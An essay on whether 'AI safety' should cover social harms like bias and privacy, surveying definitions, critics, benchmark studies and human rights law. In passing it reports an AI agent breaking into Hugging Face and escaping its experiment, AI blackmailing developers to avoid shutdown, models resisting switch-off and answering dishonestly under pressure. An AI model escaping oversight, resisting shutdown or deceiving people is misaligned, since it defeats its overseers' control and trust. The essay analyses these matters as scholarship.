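The Dutch SyRI case shows how much can fall outside AI safety. A safety researcher could study how often the software flagged honest people, but the court cared more about whether a government may secretly combine 17 categories of data about its citizens, which is largely a question of legitimacy. Yet Harding and Kirk-Giannini include loss of privacy among the social harms that AI safety should cover, and by that definition much of the case falls within the field.

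The boundary of AI safety shifts with what counts as harm, which the Safety Conception does not settle. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say in a footnote that work questioning whether an outcome is harmful, or whether it can be measured, often falls outside AI safety. In the CV-screening example, measuring the gap between older and younger applicants would be safety research, but arguing about whether a preference for recent training is a form of age bias would not. Yet researchers must settle that question before they can choose the right gap to measure.

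### Does a shared aim make one field?

A shared aim is sometimes enough to make different kinds of work one field. Public health includes vaccination, sewers and seat-belt laws, which have little in common except that they prevent illness and injury. But cancer doctors and murder detectives both try to prevent early deaths, and nobody puts them in one field. Public health also has its own degrees, journals and government departments, which probably do as much as the shared aim to hold it together.

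Even "alignment", a much narrower label than "AI safety", can hide important differences. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* lists six problems that people call "the Alignment Problem", including preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI's reasoning intelligible to people, and making sure that AI does not erode human agency. It argues that treating these as a single problem obscures what is at stake in each. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can reply that a field may contain many problems, but they still have to show that these problems belong together.

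Their better evidence is that some harms share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Filtering that text might reduce both harms, so the two groups of researchers have good reason to read each other's work. But this argument does not extend to every harm on the list. The energy used in training and the possibility that a future system will deceive its developers share neither causes nor remedies.

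Defining the field by its aims also creates a difficulty that Harding and Kirk-Giannini notice only in the Catastrophic Conception. They complain that if two papers reported similar experiments on present-day models, only the one that discussed future systems would count as safety research. But under their own definition, if two papers reported the same method of making a chatbot follow instructions, only the one whose authors wanted to reduce harm would count. The other paper's authors might just want a better product. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that much so-called alignment research is really about "building a product that people will pay for". Whether a company was doing safety research would then depend on its motives, which it has an incentive to present favourably.

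A definition based on a project's likely effects would avoid this problem. But someone would have to estimate those effects to decide whether the project belonged to the field, which is much harder than reading its stated aim.

### Does ranking by merit need one label?

The third step of the argument is nearly true by definition. Let $X$ be all the ways of spending a research budget, let $C$ be those that deal only with catastrophe, and let $H(x)$ be the harm that plan $x$ prevents. Because $C$ is part of $X$,

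$$\max_{x \in X} H(x) \ge \max_{x \in C} H(x)$$

Someone who may choose any project can do as well as someone who may choose only some of them, provided that both have the same budget and the first can recognise the best plan. Both assumptions are doubtful.

Suppose that one project would spare 1,000 people a serious injustice, and another would lower the probability of a disaster that kills a billion people by an amount $p$. If an injustice counts as much as a death, which is generous to the first project, the two are equally valuable when

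$$10^9 \times p = 1{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 10^{-6}$$

Nobody can measure whether a research project has lowered the risk of disaster by one in a million, and people do not agree even roughly on how large the risk was to begin with. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano (2022) puts the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction at around 10 to 20 percent. According to Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called the risk a "ghost story".

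A committee that shared Christiano's view would probably spend most of its money on preventing catastrophe, and one that shared Whittaker's would spend none on it. Both could honestly say they had ranked projects by merit. If the two fields have separate funders, both kinds of work get some money, which limits the damage when one view is wrong. In a single field, whoever controls the budget decides for everyone how to divide it.

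Comparing projects doesn't require a single label either. Governments compare hospitals with roads without calling both health care. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that labels influence people before any comparison takes place, because they affect which papers researchers read and which experts governments consult. That is plausible, and Roytburg and Miller's map of collaborations shows two largely separate communities. But the map doesn't show whether the labels keep the communities apart or just describe a separation that has other causes.

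Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that their proposal would divert resources from preventing catastrophe. They answer that this work would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it had the most merit. The logic is sound, but they also suspect that preventing catastrophe does not have the most merit. Someone who thinks extinction fairly likely would reasonably be alarmed, because a merged field run by people who shared that suspicion would spend less on preventing it. The Safety Conception does not require such cuts, so whether they happened would depend on who ran the field.

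### The case for separate names

David Krueger, who works on extinction risk and was a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their subject more respectable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was part of that effort. The term also covered ordinary problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The effort partly worked, but researchers with no interest in extinction then began to use the term too. Some of the original group switched to "AI existential safety", and "alignment" also became popular.

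Krueger says that "AI safety" has since become shorthand for preventing extinction again, though people also use it more broadly. A researcher recently told Krueger that they worked on alignment, not "that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to end the confusion with a name whose meaning nobody could broaden, "AI notkilleveryoneism". An essay published by MIRI (2023), the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, used the name and explained it by adding "alignment" in brackets. Few people have adopted it. It also poorly describes some of the disasters its users fear, such as AI taking permanent control of the world but leaving people alive.

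Yudkowsky's reason for wanting separate names is better than the name itself. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that keeping AI from killing everyone and making sure banks use it to lend fairly are different projects, and people usually think better about different problems when they treat them differently. Yudkowsky also guessed that AI bias researchers were widening the term to undermine work on preventing extinction. Krueger's history counts against that guess, since it has the people worried about extinction widening the term first.

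The two meanings can lead to very different standards. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It calls such a system safe if using it has at most a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, a system with a 40 percent chance of killing two billion is safe. The essay argues that anyone who reduced the risk from a sufficiently powerful system to that level would have solved most of the problem and could easily lower the risk further. This standard may make sense as a research milestone, but no public authority could use it to define tolerable risk.

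Christiano makes the most careful case for separation, though it concerns the word "alignment" more than "safety". A company can use alignment methods to make a chatbot refuse sexual jokes or avoid politics. If such chatbots become the best-known examples of alignment, people who find them irritating may turn against all alignment work, including work that might prevent a catastrophe.

The comments under Christiano's essay contain thin evidence of this. One reader described a backlash in 2022 when Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data of its picture generator, and knew of someone who had bought a powerful computer to train a model without such limits. Another reader thought that "alignment" had come to mean making AI express the correct politics. Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the work on ChatGPT.

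Alignment should also be kept separate from harm prevention because a well-aligned system can serve a harmful goal. If an employer wants to exclude older applicants, well-aligned hiring software would do so more reliably. Christiano accepts that alignment can help people do things that others dislike. He thinks people who object to those uses should try to stop them, or AI development itself, instead of hoping that nobody can control AI.

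None of this requires defining "AI safety" narrowly. Christiano has elsewhere called it reasonable to use "AI safety" for reducing the negative effects of AI in general, and "AI existential safety" for reducing the risk of existential catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would accept the first usage. They would reject the second if it meant a separate discipline, because their argument applies to any field that deals only with existential risk, whatever its name.

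In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper does not dispute Christiano's warning about inoffensive chatbots but thinks a different backlash is much more likely. Some sympathetic outsiders told Casper they felt the existential safety community had dismissed their concerns, which made them hesitate to get involved. Casper also expects work on present harms to be useful later. Laws that define the harm from a discriminatory system and give its victims some recourse could provide a legal basis for blocking a more dangerous system.

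One reader of Casper's essay reached the opposite conclusion about allies. This reader argued that anyone who wants influence inside AI companies should keep their distance from researchers on bias, because the people building AI often see those researchers as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". Both may be right about their own audiences, since a name that attracts civil rights lawyers may put off engineers. Neither Casper nor the reader offers more than personal experience to show which effect matters more.

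### Does a wide term lose its meaning?

Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, argues that no single term should cover every effect of AI, because no single organisation or profession can deal with them all. Albergotti compares AI safety with the US agency that protects people from physical harm at work. Nobody asks that agency to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions.

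The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. "Public health" is a broad term that covers both restaurant inspection and vaccine development, though different people do each job. The comparison is a stronger objection to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wish to abolish separate ethics and safety teams, because a company with a single team could easily neglect the work its manager found least interesting.

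Albergotti also fears that an argument over how an image generator portrays ethnic groups could discredit work on biological weapons, if both are called "AI safety". But Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that safety had always had a broad meaning in universities and technology companies, and that people worried about future systems were trying to narrow it. Nelson's examples of broader harms included fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers. Action against these harms has some support from both US parties.

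### Safety benchmarks and general ability

A vague term may also make it easier to pass off other kinds of progress as safety. Fearnley and Habli warn that confusing safety with other good qualities can make it hard to know what a safety test should measure. They cite research by Richard Ren and colleagues, who asked in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether well-known safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was.

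They combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. If $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised result on test $j$, its score is

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

The weights $w_j$ come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that varies most between models. This sum accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

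Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with model capability. A company could therefore expect to score better just by training a more capable model, and could then advertise the improvement as progress in safety. The correlation was generally weak for tests of bias, and more capable models did worse on tests of knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

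These results do not support keeping social harms out of AI safety. Tests of bias, a standard topic in AI ethics, were less open to safetywashing than a popular test of truthfulness. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to report how closely scores on a new benchmark track capability, which they could do whether the field is broad or narrow. A strong correlation with capability also does not make a problem unimportant, because a model that misinforms people less is better for them even if the improvement came from making it bigger.

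Ren and some of the same researchers followed this work in 2025 with a benchmark called MASK, which is meant to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer in a situation that gives it a reason to answer falsely. Larger models answered the neutral questions more accurately but were no more honest under pressure, which a test that only counted correct answers would have missed.

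### The earlier dispute over "security"

Long before the dispute over AI safety, scholars of international relations argued about whether to widen the meaning of "security", which they used for the protection of states and people, not computers. In *The Renaissance of Security Studies* (1991), Stephen Walt defined the field as the study of "the threat, use, and control of military force". Some scholars wanted to add dangers such as pollution, disease and economic recession. Walt agreed that these dangers were serious but thought adding them would destroy the field's intellectual coherence and make each problem harder to solve.

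Three years later, the United Nations Development Programme adopted a wide meaning anyway. Its *Human Development Report 1994* promoted "human security", which put the safety of individuals before that of states. The report listed seven kinds: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security.

In *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?* (2001), Roland Paris found the idea of human security so broad that it gave scholars little help in deciding what to study and governments little help in choosing between goals. But its vagueness was politically useful because it held together a coalition of governments and campaigners that had pushed for a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Paris suggested keeping "human security" as a label for research on non-military threats to societies, groups and individuals, without expecting it to explain anything or set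 priorities.

The comparison partly supports both sides. The wider term did not stop people from studying war, and researchers who needed something to count could still choose a narrow definition, as the *Human Security Report 2005* did by concentrating on violence. But Paris's complaint about priorities applies to the Safety Conception too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini tell funders to choose whatever reduces the most harm, but give them no way to weigh a lost job against a small chance of extinction.

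Research on AI catastrophe might not survive a wider definition of "AI safety" as easily as military studies survived a wider definition of "security". By 1994, the study of war had university departments and journals, and defence ministries had enormous budgets that did not depend on how professors defined the word. Research on AI catastrophe is much younger and relies heavily on a few funders and companies. But the case for widening is stronger for AI in one respect, because a single language model can produce both racist abuse and advice on making weapons, whereas recessions and nuclear weapons have little in common technically.

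Campaigners for "human security" put a different adjective before "security", so people could argue for the idea without asking anyone to give up the term "national security". Christiano's "AI existential safety" offers a similar compromise.

### Do the two concerns compete?

Häggström describes the simplest way AI safety and AI ethics might compete. If the money and attention for thinking about the effects of AI are fixed, whatever one field gains, the other loses. But publicity for one field may increase the total. Suppose the two fields share $100 million, of which $30 million goes to work on catastrophe. If publicity brings in another $25 million and $20 million of that goes to work on catastrophe, everything else still gains $5 million.

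Häggström, who works mainly on the safety side, expected to find each side telling the other to keep quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), an example of the complaint from ethics, argues that treating superintelligence as destiny puts it above democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability. It also notes that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That spending is evidence of competition for funding only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to those other causes.

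Two early studies found no sign that concern about catastrophe was crowding out concern about present harms. Häggström reports that Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics had risen substantially by the end of 2023, after two open letters on extinction risk that spring. Too much else happened that year to tell what caused the rise. Friedrich found in an experiment that people became more supportive of work on AI ethics after reading about AI safety concerns. Häggström considers neither study conclusive.

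Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a much larger test, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They conducted three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then rated their concern about various risks.

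The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines distract the public from immediate harms, at least in the short run.

This finding is much weaker evidence about funding or law. Someone answering a survey can be very worried about both extinction and bias without choosing between them, but a foundation has to divide a limited budget and a parliamentary committee has to divide limited time. The experiments also tested a fear common in AI ethics, that talk of extinction harms the cause of fairness. They did not test the fear of those who prefer a narrow definition, that calling fairness "safety" will harm the effort to prevent extinction. Researchers could test that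 by giving real funders the same proposals under either one broad heading or two separate ones, and comparing what they chose to support.

### Catastrophes that build up from smaller harms

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson took an intermediate position in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), a short article in *Science*. They wrote that people seeking power and profit use unchecked digital technologies in ways that damage democracy, human rights and social justice, and that making advanced AI safe includes reducing the risks to those values. They did not propose that safety should cover every harm, but they did include questions of power, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave mostly to other fields.

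In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives people who care only about catastrophe a reason to study smaller harms too. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

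A toy model shows the mechanism. Let $R_t$ be a society's resilience in year $t$, $h_t$ the damage that AI does to it that year, and $r_t$ the amount that people repair:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t - h_t + r_t$$

The society collapses if a shock exceeds its resilience, $R_t$. If resilience starts at 10 and falls by one each year, the society survives a shock of size 6 in the first year but not in the sixth, when resilience is 5. Anyone who studied only the final shock would miss most of the cause, which is the earlier decline in resilience.

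If Kasirzadeh is right, even researchers who care only about catastrophe can't ignore disinformation or surveillance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly describe some feared catastrophes as scaled-up versions of familiar social harms. But Kasirzadeh's theory is hard to test, because nobody knows how to measure resilience or where the threshold lies, and societies have recovered from much disinformation and economic disruption. Without a measure of resilience, an advocate could connect almost any harm to an eventual collapse.

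The accumulative view also treats present harms as important mainly for what they might lead to. To include the hospital algorithm in AI safety, a researcher would have to show that unequal care makes society more fragile, even though the treatment those patients missed is reason enough to study the algorithm.

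## The objection that safety language sidelines rights and justice

Many critics of AI companies share Harding and Kirk-Giannini's concern about social harm but do not want to call it a matter of safety. They think the word makes some harms harder to see and gives too much power to the people who decide what is safe. (Politicians who see AI safety as a cover for censorship object to it for a different reason.) The critics of AI companies make several claims, some of which hold up much better than others.

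### Harmful systems that work as designed

A delivery company can underpay its couriers with software that has no fault in it. Suppose the company collects £10 for each job and the software offers couriers a fee of $w$ pounds. If a fraction $w/10$ of them accept, the company's expected profit from each offer is

$$(10 - w)\times\frac{w}{10}$$

This is highest at £2.50, when $w = 5$. If couriers need £7 a job to earn the minimum wage, software that works perfectly will underpay every courier who accepts. Making it more accurate or protecting it from hackers would not help them.

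In *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic*, Deepak P. (2024), of Queen's University Belfast, fears that companies will give exploitation "a veneer of safety" by selling harmful products as "safe AI". The paper's examples of such products include algorithms that set gig workers' pay to maximise a platform's profit, racist predictive policing and discriminatory insurance pricing.

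Deepak reaches this conclusion by asking what people could mean by safe AI. They might mean only that software works as expected, which is ordinary quality control, or that hackers cannot make it misbehave. They might also mean that it does nothing undesirable, which would cover unfair pay, but Deepak thinks that in practice this last meaning covers only harm people can see. A job applicant whom software rejects because of race or gender usually has to prove the discrimination, and may have no way to do so unless the software gives reasons. Deepak therefore wants companies to disclose their code, their training data, the objectives they give a system, and the reasons for each decision. The US executive order of 2023 required developers to share safety results with the government, which would be little use to the applicant.

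The general point is sound because a system can meet its specification and still treat people badly. The evidence that the safety label makes this problem worse is weaker. Deepak gives no case of a company using the label to defend a discriminatory product, and relies partly on a change of wording in Europe. In the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, safety mostly referred to the safety of people, while a European Parliament press release of December 2023 referred to ensuring that AI "is safe". Deepak infers that people had become less important. But the same sentence of the press release included a promise to respect fundamental rights, and the Act as adopted protects them alongside health and safety.

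A safety assessment could also deal with the couriers' pay. If couriers helped to write the list of losses, they would probably include earning less than the minimum wage, and the analyst could add the constraint $w \ge 7$. The software would then offer £7, and the company's expected profit would fall from £2.50 to £2.10 an offer. Adding the constraint is easy, but somebody must have the power to make the company give up the 40 pence. And if a courier objects to having an algorithm set their pay at all, the constraint would improve the algorithm but leave it in place.

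### Safety for whom?

Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, challenged the priorities of Britain's AI Safety Summit in a speech in November 2023. If an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, Harris asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, interprets this as the question "safety for whom?" People who study extinction risk describe it as a risk to all of humanity, and Wang thinks this can hide how differently AI affects particular groups.

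Averages can hide such differences even when nobody is talking about extinction. Suppose that a hospital's triage program makes dangerous mistakes with 1 percent of 95,000 patients from the majority population and 6 percent of 5,000 patients from a minority. The overall rate is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 95{,}000 + 0.06 \times 5{,}000}{100{,}000} = 0.0125$$

A hospital with a 2 percent limit would accept the program, even though the program is six times as dangerous for minority patients. If the hospital applied the same limit to each group separately, the program would fail. Safety engineers can therefore account for who is at risk if they know which groups to compare. They are most likely to miss a group that has no part in the assessment, so there is good reason to include affected people from the start. The woman in Harris's example is even easier to miss, because she may never have used the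 program that made the pictures.

But Harris did not reject the word "safety". *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) reports that the same speech called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. Chen, the policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, thought this was smart politics but feared that it would limit the remedies people could ask for.

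Chen supports the objection with a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promoting a right to safety, which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made "lawful" violence by the state more legitimate. Reform then focused on modernising the police and following proper procedures, and helped lead to mass imprisonment. Chen expects something similar with AI, where people who object to constant surveillance may be offered an audit of the surveillance software.

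Safety language could narrow the debate to how to fix a system rather than whether to use it, but rights language could do the same. The SyRI ruling, for example, left the Dutch government free to try again with better safeguards. Safety law can also ban systems rather than only require audits, as the EU has done with nudification apps.

Wang is less worried than Chen about sharing the word "safety" and calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets different groups work together without agreeing on exactly what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination in its account of safe systems, while a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang does not want to settle on one definition, because an open dispute lets the public argue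 about what AI should be for. Leaving the definition open is attractive in politics, but an inspector who has to approve or reject a model needs one.

For people who study extinction, the obvious answer to "safety for whom?" is everyone. Extinction would end everyone's rights, including those of the woman in Harris's example, so working to prevent it does not neglect her. But that answer identifies only who would be harmed. A company's owners may take much of the profit from a dangerous system while the whole world shares the risk, and most people have no say in whether the company takes that risk.

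In Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a group of human rights advocates call AI safety a distraction, for now, from the unequal effects of AI, though they would accept it as a valuable goal if it "prioritizes the safety of all groups". If they mean that it makes the public stop caring about present harms, Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments are evidence against them. But the experiments do not show whose experience governments listen to when they write the rules, which is the advocates' main complaint.

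### Technical language and who decides

Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, object to treating risk as a property of an AI model. If the danger is inside the model, the developer and its technical experts seem the natural people to manage it. Words such as "safeguards" and "mitigations" draw attention to technical fixes, and questions about who should pay for the harm or be held responsible for it come later, if at all.

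The critics' best example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. News organisations wrote of a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had identified an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May, well before the company disclosed the break-in. An independent investigation described several human decisions that contributed to the incident, although it had ruled questions of governance out of scope. Anyone who sees the event mainly as a machine escaping is likely to overlook the people who designed the experiment, though it took technical investigators to find out what those people had decided.

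Another of their examples fits less well. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible jailbreak. Domino and Weedon complain that officials gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and that discussion was limited to the models' capabilities. This technical framing helped keep the public out of the decision, but it did not leave the decision to Anthropic, which disputed the government's concern and still had to comply.

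*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how people in AI safety sustain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The researchers analysed the community's practices in online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They illustrate the result with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and continues to read the community's papers in the evening. By then the community has influenced the student's morals, career and technical opinions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community has a lasting influence on how others think about AI because its members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

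This kind of study is good at showing how a community works, but it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine in depth parallel communities such as AI ethics, which also have conferences, mentors and favourite funders. Explaining how people come to hold a belief also doesn't show that the belief is wrong.

Funding has also changed since the period they describe. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes and funding bodies joined what had been a "one-donor field". Investors put about $268 million into safety start-ups. These new sources make a small circle of donors a weaker explanation of what the field studies now. They do not prove that new people are making the decisions, since a government institute can still hire from the old community.

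Even a sympathetic observer might worry that AI safety research is insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own, escaping some of academia's baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), make the broader charge that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology appear to constrain what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. That charge needs qualifying, because Deepak's survey of the field lists four conferences on fairness, ethics and social good that the main professional society in computing helped to set up within a decade.

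Replacing technical language with legal language would not necessarily give the public a say. The SyRI case also depended on specialists, and organisations had to bring it on the public's behalf. Affected people need a formal role before experts decide what to measure, whether those experts are technical or legal.

### Engineers who want the word back

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argue that AI safety falls short of established safety practice. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they point out that governments and engineers developed limits on acceptable risk for nuclear systems during the Cold War, and that safety-critical and defence systems still have to meet limits of this kind. Nobody has agreed on equivalent limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies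 and safety organisations have instead set their own, and justified them by invoking an arms race and speculative existential risks. They call this "safety revisionism", in which developers replace established methods and terms with vaguer ones and end up with lower standards. They are especially worried about general-purpose models in military systems.

Some arithmetic shows how demanding the older standards can be. If a system fails independently with probability $p$ on each test, the chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough clean results that

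$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

If a chatbot answers 3,000 test questions without a mistake, this shows only that it probably fails less than once in 1,000 times on similar questions. Aviation regulators expect the kind of failure that destroys an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers could never show this by testing alone, so they also rely on backup systems and a detailed understanding of how each part can fail. Nobody yet has that kind of understanding of a large language model.

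Singhal concludes that developers set their own standards in company frameworks, which supports part of this argument. Dobbe also supports part of it by applying what safety engineers call the "curse of flexibility" to general-purpose AI. Software is so easy to extend that people keep adding functions until nobody can foresee how they will interact.

Under the engineers' definition, the tolerable risk depends on the use, so a developer could correctly reply that a chatbot that drafts letters does not need to be as reliable as an aircraft. But a hospital or an army using the model would still have to show that it meets the standard for its own, much more dangerous use.

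Returning to the engineering tradition would not satisfy everyone who dislikes how "safety" is used now. That tradition developed around injury, property and the environment, so returning to it could restore high standards of evidence and still leave out people such as rejected job applicants. Deepak and Chen distrust the safety label, while Khlaaf and Myers West want to restore its older meaning. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, also wants to keep the word but give it a broader mandate, and objects that the fixation on extinction sidelines the work of safety and system engineers.

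### Where the field came from

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres make a more fundamental attack in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that a system with no defined purpose cannot be properly tested for safety, and ask why so many organisations nevertheless want to build AGI. They attribute this goal to a family of overlapping movements for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements look forward to radically enhanced people, superintelligent machines or a vast future civilisation. Gebru and Torres trace their ideals to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that racist and ableist attitudes have survived in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to escape accountability for harm to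 marginalised groups.

A belief's origin does not determine whether it is true. If an AI system resists being switched off in an experiment, other researchers can repeat the experiment, and the result will not depend on what the first team thought about eugenics. It would also be unfair to assume that people who worry about extinction today share the views of those who influenced their predecessors.

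Origins matter more to the choice of what to study. Bostrom, an important figure for longtermists, gave a calculation in 2013 that shows how. If the future could contain at least $10^{16}$ human lives, then lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

lives, or a hundred million. Hardly any injustice to people alive now could compete with that. Anyone who reasons this way will put discrimination far down the list without disliking the people who suffer from it.

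But the case for worrying about extinction does not depend on future lives. If AI had a 1 percent chance of killing the roughly eight billion people now alive, the expected loss would be 80 million deaths. Someone who rejected longtermism entirely could still make preventing that their first priority. The case then depends on whether 1 percent is close to right, and critics would do better to challenge that estimate than its intellectual origins. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) takes a more direct approach by reviewing the unstated assumptions behind existential risk from AI.

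The worry is also older than most of the movements on Gebru and Torres's list. Wang quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, about half a century before effective altruism began, that the catastrophe of machine "dominance" would come closer as machines became more capable.

### Türk's warning and the limits of human rights law

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, is responsible for defending the rights that critics accuse the safety field of neglecting. In *HRC63*, his speech opening a session of the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, Türk (2026) agreed with people inside the industry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful".

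Türk called for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines. He also asked for independent verification and much closer security cooperation within the industry. In the same passage, he called for attention to AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment, and complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over the technology.

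A week later, Türk wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He wanted governments to verify what AI systems can do and to make companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for and addressing ways their products might violate rights. He urged the United States and China to align their approaches so that competition did not lower standards. Türk used "AI safety" in a wide sense that includes protecting people, communities, institutions and future generations, and said that effects on human rights should be the main measure of AI's risks.

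His priorities had changed since February. Asked in New Delhi about the biggest human rights risks from AI, he talked about inequity, bias and discrimination, as Sharma (2026) reports in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*. The change was only partial, because in the same interview he compared AI developers to Frankenstein and warned of wars that humans no longer controlled. The September speech did not explain how AI might threaten humanity, and the dangers a spokeswoman gave as examples were serious but fell well short of extinction. She mentioned disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions and cited the Hugging Face incident, according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026).

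Türk cited industry insiders, so his warning is not independent evidence that the danger is real. But it counts against the idea that people must choose between worrying about extinction and worrying about human rights. He objected to the concentration of power in technology companies as strongly as many of the critics do, and still asked for measures that safety researchers want, such as outside verification.

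His demands also show how much human rights law depends on governments. The United States, where several of the leading companies are based, stopped participating in the Human Rights Council in 2025 and opposed Türk's second term. Türk told the council that chronic underfunding was endangering the UN's treaty bodies, the committees that check whether states keep their human rights promises. The advocates in Just Security, who consider human rights the best available basis for governing AI, admit that recent AI laws and agreements either "lack teeth" or exempt some of the most harmful uses.

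Rights can also be vague, and a developer who wants to know how much personal data is too much may have to wait years for a court to decide. A numerical safety limit can be badly chosen, but the developer knows what it is without waiting for a ruling.

Companies are a further difficulty because human rights treaties mostly bind states. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business asks what leverage anyone would have if a major AI company declined to comply. National courts provide some leverage. According to UN News (2025), Türk observed that courts in countries including Brazil, Thailand, the United Kingdom and the United States had recently found that companies can be held accountable for abuses linked to their operations, supply chains or environmental practices. A person harmed by an AI product could try to build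 on such rulings, but only if they can find out that the product harmed them and their country's courts will hear the case.

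## What AI safety research and company policies cover

Arguments for a wide meaning of AI safety don't necessarily change what safety researchers study or what companies test for. A count of conference papers gives some idea of whether the research has changed. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort by subject 69,290 of the papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. The steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580. Ethics papers stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

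As safety research grew, it paid little attention to social harm. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 246 (11 percent) mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them just as an attribute in a data set, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

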